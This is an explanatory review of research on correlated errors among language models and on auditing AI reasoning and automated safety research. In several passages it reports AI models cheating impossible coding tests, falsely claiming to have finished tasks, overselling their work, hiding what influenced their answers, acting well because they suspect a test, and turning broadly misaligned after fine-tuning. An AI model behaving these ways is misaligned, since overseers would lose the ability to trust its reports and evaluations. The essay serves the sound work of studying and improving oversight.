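In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used two public collections of answers. In the first, from a Stanford leaderboard called Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In the second, from the model-sharing website Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. The rate there was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

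Two models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Even after allowing for this, the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided. Users can't always tell which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched errors in the key. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because some of their right answers differed from the key and were marked wrong.

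Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked more closely at how similarity between models relates to their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes accurate models look similar. The team's measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could take. It is 0 for models that agree no more than chance predicts and 1 for models that always agree. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets they tried.

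They also found that models give higher marks to models that resemble them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's written answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% right, compared with 41%). All nine markers still showed this tendency after the team allowed for the accuracy of the models being marked.

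AI models' forecasting errors are also correlated, though the main figure needs careful interpretation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events on the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the effective-number formula, three such models count as about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation was almost the same (0.78) after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

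Part of that correlation comes from the way Spiro measured errors, as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and each picks a random probability between 40% and 60% for every question. If half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of about 0.99, because both forecasts are far too low whenever an event happens and far too high whenever it doesn't. So the 0.77 partly reflects how hard the events were to predict. It still shows that averaging the three models gains little. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault.

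Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all fifteen got 84.3%. If fifteen models with the same average accuracy, about 75%, made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time, so the inclusion of weak models, the worst of which got 58%, doesn't explain the result. When these models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't show which one.

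### Newer models and bigger panels

Most of the models in the two 2025 studies are now old, but newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with a known right choice. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Five small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

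The strong and weak models made largely different mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.07 between a strong model's errors and a weak model's. Adding the five weak models to a panel of six strong ones therefore doubled the panel's effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the enlarged panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%), so adding models that make different mistakes is useful only if those models are also fairly accurate.

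In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer most of 100 people had given counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

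Copies of one model make even more similar errors than different models do. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a single model traded forecasts with each other. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

| Source | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 models forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
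| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture* | 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 strong and 5 weak models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The rows come from different tasks, so they don't rank the panels fairly.

The cause of shared errors is unsettled. The title of the prediction-market paper attributes them to preference optimisation, which trains a model to give responses that people prefer. But when Hossain and colleagues applied one form of it to three small models, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

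AI models do not always share errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used a different measure of error, Claude's and Gemini's error patterns were almost unrelated across 62 tasks (correlation 0.12).

Mathematics is a more important exception. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers answer the same questions separately. On 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the four models never all agreed on a wrong answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so many different wrong answers are possible. Finding no such agreement in 60 problems is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%. They all gave the same wrong answer on 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions and 14% of a set of general questions with up to ten options.

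Liu also tested the advice to ask a different colleague rather than the same one again. The model Qwen3-235B tried each of the 30 problems from the 2024 competition twelve times. Its most common answer was right on 11 problems. When the four-model panel voted to choose among the same attempts, the chosen answer was right on 17, the most possible from those attempts. On the science questions, the panel's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

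### Other reasons for the same wrong answer

These studies show that models often err together, but a shared faulty method is only one of several possible explanations.

One reason AI models make the same errors is that some questions are harder than others, as in Knight and Leveson's missile experiment. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and each of two unrelated models correctly answers 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones. Each model is wrong on 40% of the questions, so someone who ignores difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 16%, but both are wrong on 28%. The differences in difficulty alone give their errors a correlation of 0.51.

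Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, went back to the Helm and Hugging Face data with this in mind. They borrowed a formula from educational testing, which gives the probability of a right answer as

Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how much ability matters for that question, and Φ converts the total into a probability. They applied it to every answer option separately, which also allows for some wrong options being more tempting than others. The correlations shrank a great deal, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

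This weakens the earlier findings but doesn't refute them. The formula estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which seemed unrelated to each other when analysed alone. The correlations appeared only as the team added models from other companies. The team also proved that a formula with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming that the models depend on each other. They concluded that they couldn't tell whether the Helm models share faults. In the Hugging Face data, some similarity remained that seemed to follow who had made each model.

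Other teams have estimated difficulty from an outside source. Kohli used the amount of disagreement among the 100 people, which explained 13% to 34% of the panel's shortfall even in the more detailed analysis. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of the small models. Adjusting for these errors barely changed the correlation among the strong models on one set of questions (from 0.465 to 0.467) and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Neither adjustment is complete, because questions that are hard for a weak model may not be hard for a strong one.

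Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than these estimates predicted. The excess was about twice as large for pairs with the most similar ordinary writing as for pairs with the least similar. They measured similarity by how much a file-compression program could save by compressing two models' responses together. Someone without an answer key might use this similarity to choose a checker, although its link to shared errors was fairly weak.

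Models can also give the same "wrong" answer because the question is bad. Manrique and colleagues found that two of the ten hardest questions in their Colombian law test referred to a document the models hadn't been given, and one depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for them to have learned. Another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". They classed two more as ambiguous or about contested legal doctrine.

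The models may also have learned the same false fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large collections of training text contain many factual errors, which models can repeat. For example, any model trained on the documents that give the doubtful 40% figure for irrigated crops may well give it too. Two models could reason perfectly and still share this verdict error because both had copied it.

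A pattern in the errors can be evidence of a shared method. In the 51 pairs of sentences that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong, about half of the models' errors were contradictions that most people did not see. A single false belief would not cause that error across unrelated sentences. The models may share a habit of reading too strictly, which would be a method error. Or they may use the word "contradiction" in a more technical sense than the people did, in which case it is less clear that anyone is wrong. The correlation is the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to test the models' reasoning more directly to distinguish them.

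### Whether a fault spreads inside one model

Comparing models gives little evidence about whether one bad habit affects many of a single model's answers. One way to test this is to ask one model the same questions many times and see which answers go wrong together. Ali (2026) did this in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and found no detectable pattern when each answer was drawn independently. A pattern appeared only when all the questions in one run shared a random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt.

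Models can still have method errors. A permanent fault in a model is a constant bias, like a misprint on a measuring tape that someone keeps using. It would make the same questions go wrong in every run, but would create no correlation between the errors on those questions.

Failures cluster within long tasks. *CLASHarness* (2026) describes computer tasks that each have several checks. Claude Opus 5 passed 63% of the checks overall and passed every check on 25% of the tasks, compared with the 11% expected if its failures were independent. A mistake early in a task can cause this clustering without a faulty method, by spoiling everything that depends on it.

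A more informative experiment is to change one thing about a model and see what else changes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. Afterwards, the model gave alarming answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For instance, its answers to a request for views on humans and AI sometimes included the claim that AI should enslave people. On a selected set of such questions, about 20% of its answers were alarming, while the original model gave no such answers. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

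The researchers also tried the same insecure code, but had the user say it was for teaching a computer security class. The alarming answers mostly went away. So what spread was probably something the examples implied about the kind of assistant who would write bad code, rather than the code itself.

Later researchers disagree about the mechanism. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some think that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character, or *persona*, that the model had already learned from its original training text, while others emphasise the intent that the examples suggest, or features of the training process. The first group has the most direct evidence, because researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that they can adjust to make the bad behaviour stronger or weaker. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations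 depend on complicated, subjectively defined ways of altering a model's internal activity.

If the persona explanation is right, emergent misalignment looks a lot like a method error, because one underlying change affects answers on many topics. But the comparison has limits. A model that plays a villain may be reasoning well towards bad ends, in which case its method isn't at fault. The change also doesn't affect every answer. Four in five of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

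The size of the effect is uncertain too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the usual score changes substantially when a different judge or cut-off is applied to the same answers, and that it doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also describes some attempted cures that only hid the problem. The treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when something in the context triggered it, so a checker who sampled only standard questions would have missed the problem.

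Work on individual facts gives more mixed results. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a small part of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Tests the following year showed that edits like this often stayed local when they shouldn't have. A model edited to name a new British prime minister would usually do so when asked directly, but could still name the old one's spouse when asked who the prime minister was married to.

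Those editing techniques are now mostly of historical interest. A newer approach is to train the model on many documents written as if a false claim were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) found that a claim implanted this way often behaves like a real belief. It influences estimates several logical steps away, and the model keeps to it when challenged. Claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world were much less stable.

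A false fact can therefore stay local or spread, depending largely on how the model learned it. But it seems to spread differently from emergent misalignment. An implanted fact affects the questions to which it is relevant, as a wrong lemma affects the theorems that rely on it. Insecure code has no logical bearing on whether AI should enslave people, so training on it must have affected answers to that question in some other way, such as through a general disposition. This is some evidence that errors in method spread further than errors in verdict, even within a single model. A cleaner test would use the same training technique to give one copy of a model a false fact and another a bad rule of inference, then count how many unrelated answers changed in each.

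### When AI systems do safety research

Some developers hope that AI systems will do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this could go badly wrong even if none of the systems is trying to sabotage the work.

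In one plan, today's AI agents research whether the next generation is safe. People or agents then combine the results into an overall estimate of the chance that the new system is *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the new system goes into use and helps assess its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues expect trouble with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. Because agents learn partly from human approval, training won't remove the kinds of error that human judges consistently miss, and the errors that survive will tend to be the ones that reviewers don't notice. Agents may also share weights and training data, produce more papers than anyone can review carefully, and eventually use arguments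 that people can't follow.

They add that agents may make mistakes unlike any that humans make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. This reason seems weaker than the others, because a reviewer who doesn't share a fault is usually better placed to notice it, and after seeing one such file name could easily look for more.

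Their main example of a shared fault involves ten papers that each give some evidence that a new system isn't scheming. All ten assume the *persona selection model*, a theory that an AI's behaviour comes from a character it learned to play in training. Each paper may be otherwise sound, but if the theory is wrong, all ten could fail.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a scheming system would pass each study one time in five. If the studies were independent, it would pass all ten about once in ten million attempts. Now suppose the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming system passes every study. It then passes all ten about one time in twenty. If someone initially puts the probability of scheming at 10% and knows that a safe system always passes, ten passes should lower that probability to about 1 in 180. Treating the studies as independent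 would lower it to about 1 in 90 million.

A flawed metric can do similar damage. Human researchers now usually invent the metrics for progress, and agents try to improve the scores. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start inventing metrics too, and a flaw in a metric would then affect all later research that tries to improve scores on it. Suppose an agent measures a model's honesty by how often the model expresses uncertainty. Researchers could raise the score by training models to express uncertainty even about questions they reliably answer correctly. One wrong verdict, that the metric is a good measure of honesty, would then be part of the method of every study that used it.

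This argument is about what is likely, and Bowkis and colleagues did no experiment to test it, though they cite measurements of recent models. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in OpenAI's tests GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes misrepresent their work, but not that the errors in different papers are correlated or that reviewers would miss them. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The studies of correlated answers support the claim about shared faults more directly, but they mostly used short questions with known answers, which are very different from a research project.

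Human researchers also share errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and brain-imaging laboratories used the same faulty cluster test for about two decades. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human reviewers share biases and that some errors would go undetected whoever did the work, but they claim that these errors would be harder to find if AI systems did it.

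The evidence for that comparison is weak. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. However, the right answer was the majority view of the same group of people, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct. This makes the people look more independent than they were. Spiro contrasts the models' correlation of 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the human range comes from earlier research, not from the same questions.

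Some of the models' faults may have come from people. Spiro compared the topics on which the three models were too confident or too doubtful with those on which human forecasters had gone wrong before ChatGPT existed, and found a correlation of 0.87. With only five topics, this could be a coincidence. If it isn't, replacing AI researchers with human ones would leave some of the shared faults in place, and human reviewers would be especially likely to miss them.

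Bowkis and colleagues base more of their argument on how errors get corrected. Physicists gave up the aether after experiments went against it, and nobody was harmed while they were wrong. If a safety assessment is wrong, the first clear sign might be harmful behaviour by a system already in use. The same would be true of an assessment written entirely by people, so there is reason to be careful about any shared assumption, whoever made it. To test whether AI systems do worse than people, the paper suggests giving them records of completed human research projects and comparing how well the AI systems and people continue the work.

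## Auditing an AI reasoner's methods

Someone who receives a research report from an AI agent can examine the report or the agent that produced it. In a 2025 essay about automating alignment research, Carlsmith calls the first *output-focused* evaluation and the second *process-focused* evaluation. The essay's example is a string theory textbook by a group of professors. Few readers could check the equations, but many could find out whether other physicists respect the professors and teach from their book.

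Most real evaluation considers both output and process, and Carlsmith thinks the process matters more as people become less able to judge the output. People already have some evidence about a human colleague's process, because they usually have good reason to think the colleague is trying to do good research and not just to impress a reviewer. They have much less evidence of this kind about an AI.

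People's ability to judge output varies a lot between fields. Some tasks have a single number to improve, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Biologists and physicists rarely have such a number, but they can run experiments and check each other's mathematics, and Carlsmith thinks their record is fairly good. Philosophy, futurism and other work that Carlsmith calls conceptual research have no such number and no such checks. Researchers think and argue until they reach a view, and they never get to see the answer. Carlsmith considers the human record of evaluating this work pretty weak because disagreements are so widespread and persistent. Some alignment research is conceptual, including parts of any argument that a new system is safe enough to use.

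For conceptual research, auditors have to predict whether an AI that does well on work people can check will also do well on work they can't. Auditors can ask it new questions with known answers, compare its answers across related questions, read its stated reasoning, or inspect its internal activity.

### Fresh questions with known answers

For this audit, someone writes questions that the model can't have seen, because it could otherwise repeat an answer from its training text without using the method under test. The writer must also know the answers from another source. The audit produces a success rate and a list of failures.

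Few questions in philosophy have settled answers, but logic can settle some questions about what people ought to do. Suppose everyone who borrows a book must return it, and Ann has borrowed one. Then Ann must return it. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several models on problems of this kind. GPT-4o solved every problem with a categorical argument (one that states its rules outright), but only 73% of those with a hypothetical argument (one built on an "if").

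The gap between the two forms is more useful to an auditor than either score. A weakness tied to the form of an argument could affect every topic on which the model argues that way, so it looks like a method error. GPT-4o also scored 98% on the hypothetical problems after seeing worked examples, and 100% when it reasoned step by step. So it could handle these arguments, but by default it often didn't. (GPT-4o is an old model. Current ones might well get everything right, and an auditor would need harder questions.)

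It is hard to know whether performance on a test carries over to other work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study that compared how often models respected warnings in test cases and in similar situations in ordinary use. The models studied often reason about what an evaluator wants. They respected warnings more often in ordinary use, although one might expect such models to behave better when they suspect a test. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better outside it, so the test was a reasonable guide to which models would misbehave more, but a poor guide to how often they would misbehave.

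OpenAI could discover this because it can check afterwards whether a model ignored a warning, but nobody can check whether a model was right about the moral status of insects. An auditor who uses logic problems to judge a model's reasoning about insects has to assume that skill at one carries over to the other, which is the problem of the criterion again. A scheming model makes this worse because it could deliberately answer the test questions well.

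### Comparing answers to related questions

An auditor without an answer key can put the same question in several wordings, or ask a set of questions whose answers constrain one another, and count the conflicts. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) illustrates such constraints with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which someone has drawn a single cross in a noughts-and-crosses grid. Suppose a model's answers rule out the top row, the bottom row and the right-hand square of the middle row. Together they rule out the whole right-hand column, so if another answer places the cross in that column, an auditor can tell that at least one answer is wrong without seeing the grid.

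In *Lie to Me*, the largest recent test of this kind, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included one in which the user suggests an answer. In about 36,000 runs with a hint, the models changed their answers to follow it 10,276 times, or about 29% of the time. Young had the correct answers but didn't need them to count the changes.

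A changed answer is not always an error, since someone who hears that a professor prefers answer B has some reason to reconsider answer A. An auditor looking for faults should therefore vary things that ought to make no difference, such as the order of the options.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI systems could overcome errors in their training text because true statements fit together and false ones don't. Queloz accepts that this could work for geography. If one belief puts New York east of San Francisco and another puts it west, at least one of them is false. But many philosophers, including Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, have held that values such as honesty and kindness are distinct, that they conflict, and that no common scale measures one against the other. On this view, it can be true both that honesty requires me to tell a friend what I think of his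 novel and that kindness requires me not to. Queloz concludes that a conflict between two beliefs about values needn't mean that either is mistaken.

Queloz writes about how AI systems learn, but an auditor who counts conflicts would lose the same tool. The loss seems limited, though. A conflict of values doesn't explain why a model would answer that breaking a certain promise is acceptable, then give the opposite answer when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. And the two claims about the novel don't contradict each other once the model specifies which value each depends on.

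Comparing a model's overall judgments works well for rewordings of one case but badly for cases that are merely similar. Suppose a model advises honesty about one friend's novel and silence about another friend's paintings. A defender of Berlin and Williams can say that the importance of honesty varies with the circumstances and that no general rule fixes by how much. Kagan's objection to adding up moral factors supports the same reply. An auditor then has no simple way to tell a sensitive judgment from an arbitrary one.

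*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies to Queloz that the problem lies in the design of AI systems, not in ethics. It claims that current designs take no account of how truths fit together in any subject. If that is right, auditors should also find many conflicts in factual subjects, where a conflict does show a mistake. The claim is hard to reconcile with how good the best systems have become at mathematics, where everything has to fit together.

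A failure on this audit is more informative than a pass, since a model could apply a bad moral rule consistently. Passes may also become less informative. Queloz notes that researchers are exploring ways to train models directly for consistency, and such training could leave a faulty method in place while removing the conflicts that would have revealed it.

### Reading the stated reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can grade it. *MoReBench* (2025) does this for moral reasoning. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, some about ordinary life and some about choices an AI agent might face. Each criterion covers one thing that good reasoning about the dilemma should include or avoid, and is weighted by importance. An AI grader decides which criteria a model's reasoning meets.

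MoReBench also checked whether the marking favours one conclusion over another. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote good, middling and poor reasoning towards a given conclusion, and another group wrote good reasoning towards the opposite one. The marks separated the three levels of quality. The two sets of good reasoning averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily produce. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a modest bias, but the result is fairly direct evidence that people can mark moral reasoning without first agreeing on the answer.

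This method can't correct for the experts' own habits of reasoning. If most of them had assumed that moral factors simply add up, their criteria would have rewarded models for adding them.

The 14 models in the main results met an average of 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of the criteria for explaining how competing considerations bear on one another. Gemini-2.5-Pro met 27% of the latter criteria and a large Qwen model met 65%. The models' overall scores had almost no correlation with their scores on tests of mathematics, coding or general reasoning. Fourteen models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason for caution about judging a model's moral reasoning by its success on questions with known answers.

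Some of these differences may come from how much of their reasoning the models write down, since a model gets no credit for weighing two duties if it doesn't say so. In several families the smaller models outscored the largest one, and MoReBench suggests that large models may leave more of their reasoning unstated.

A worse problem for an auditor is reasoning that leaves out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Young, who later used the same design, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of candour. When training had taught a model to exploit hints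 for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young's 12 models did better overall, but the rate at which they acknowledged a hint's influence varied widely, with 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The exact rates depend on the classification method, and three methods applied to the same cases gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young's keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an auditor who reads only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgments.

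*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every omission as unfaithful, arguing that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It adds that a mention of the hint can also mislead, because a model may bring it up while checking its answer at the end, even though the hint didn't influence the reasoning. This is a reasonable defence of the models, but it is less useful to an auditor, who can't find out what produced the answer from an account that leaves it out, even innocently.

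### Inspecting the activity inside the model

Written reasoning may be getting less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both make it more important to look at the numbers inside a model while it works.

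One recent tool turns the numbers in a model's internal activity into sentences. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic trains it. One part writes a description of the activity at some moment, and another part tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training continues until the rebuilt activity is close to the original.

Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, Claude learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. The tool's descriptions of its internal activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of the 16 evaluations Anthropic ran, the tool found signs that Claude recognised a test more than 5% of the time, but in most of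 them Claude hardly ever said so in its reasoning.

"Do what the examiner wants" is itself a method. It gives excellent results in tests but could give quite different ones elsewhere, and an auditor would not be able to detect it from the AI's answers or stated reasoning.

The descriptions could still be wrong, because training rewards a sentence for helping to rebuild the activity, whether or not it is true, and a sentence that sounds like a thought is easy to believe. Researchers had similar trouble with an earlier approach, which tried to match combinations of artificial neurons to concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams who mapped the same AI got different maps. A combination that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to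 God.

Researchers have since lowered their ambitions. Lindsey says Anthropic's team used to aim for a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms, and now prefers work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. That complete understanding has proved difficult to reach, but turning internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

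Others are more hopeful. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron settings in one Qwen model have a single main job, far more than most researchers had believed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this work important but thinks some of the excitement was excessive. An auditor of methods would want to see the intermediate steps between a question and a model's answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that picks out these steps better than its predecessors, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

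Even a perfect readout would only show the auditor what the model did, and the auditor would still have to recognise it as a mistake. The problem is obvious when a model behaves well because it suspects a test. But if the readout showed a model rejecting a theory because one of its consequences was unsettling, an auditor with the same habit would mistake this for good philosophy.

### Whether a separate audit is worth its cost

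Suppose a method gets 60% of its verdicts wrong. By the detection formula, a checker who shares the method and examines twenty verdicts has a 21% chance of finding an error. An auditor who asks five fresh questions with known answers, and recognises a wrong answer 80% of the time, has a 96% chance if the fault affects questions of that kind. But the fault may appear only on questions without known answers, which this test leaves out. If there is a 30% chance that the fault affects questions with known answers, the audit has a 29% chance of finding it.

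The table adds invented prices of £50 for an output check and £400 for writing a new question with a reliable answer. The last column gives the average amount spent per faulty method found, assuming one reasoner in ten has the faulty method.

| Check | Chance of finding the fault | Cost per faulty method found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 output checks, checker shares the method | 21% | £47,000 |
| The same, but a checker who misses one error misses them all | 2% | £500,000 |
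| 5 known-answer tests, fault certain to show | 96% | £21,000 |
| 5 known-answer tests, 30% chance that it shows | 29% | £69,000 |
| 50 known-answer tests, 30% chance that it shows | 30% | £667,000 |

The known-answer tests find the fault more often than the output checks when the fault has more than about a 22% chance of showing. They can still be worse value, as they are here at 30% if each output check gives an independent chance of noticing the error. Under the second row's assumption, which is probably closer to the truth, the tests are much cheaper.

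Adding more tests of the same kind is nearly useless, because even fifty questions can't reveal a fault that doesn't appear in their subject. If the fault has a separate 30% chance of appearing in an unrelated subject, five questions from that subject would raise the total chance of finding it from 29% to 49%. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore use it to test a variety of subjects.

One wrong answer in five isn't enough to reject a method. A sound reasoner who slips on 5% of questions would fail at least one of the five tests about 18% of the time. Requiring two failures lowers that to 1.5%, but it also lowers the chance of catching the faulty method (when the fault shows) from 96% to 79%.

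Whether £69,000 is a lot to pay for an audit depends on how much work the reasoner will do, because the price of an audit is fixed, while the damage from a bad method grows with the number of verdicts. That price would be hard to justify for a model that will answer a hundred low-stakes questions, but it is small for a model that will do much of a company's safety research.

The most important figure, the 30%, is a guess. Researchers could measure it instead by training copies of a model to have a particular bad habit and seeing which tests reveal it. Carlsmith hopes AI systems will soon run many experiments of this kind on how behaviour generalises. The measurement would cover only habits that researchers had thought to plant.

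Companies have begun to pay for audits of process. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, with access to training data, unreleased models and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz argues that this access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether the company would notice, so a model that reasons badly in good faith could still pass.

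### Judgment that runs through the whole of the work

Some people who work on alignment doubt that an AI's judgment can be audited separately from the rest of its work. An agent that programs an experiment makes dozens of decisions, such as how to organise the code, which results to plot and which odd patterns to mention, and they are scattered through work that looks purely technical. An auditor who picks out the "judgment questions" for special attention will miss nearly all of these decisions, and checking every one is impractical.

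The number of decisions is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because the detection formula doesn't depend on the total. If 60% of an agent's decisions were bad, a checker with an independent answer key could pick five at random and would very probably find a bad one, whether the agent had made fifty decisions or fifty million. But the checker usually doesn't have an answer key. No reference book lists the patterns that an agent should have mentioned, and a reader can't tell from a graph which other graphs the agent decided not to draw.

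The objection also helps the auditor in one way. If a single habit of judgment affects everything a model does, it should affect the checkable work too, and the chance that a known-answer test reveals it should be well above 30%. Similarly, a tester can detect a misprint on a tape measure by measuring something of known length with the whole tape, without isolating the misprinted part.

But those who raise the objection can reasonably reply that if training mainly removes the errors reviewers notice, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, a bad habit may have disappeared from the checkable work but not from the rest. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives some support for this from experience. It describes how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't,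 mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check. A test of short questions with clear answers would have made these models look more reliable than they were.

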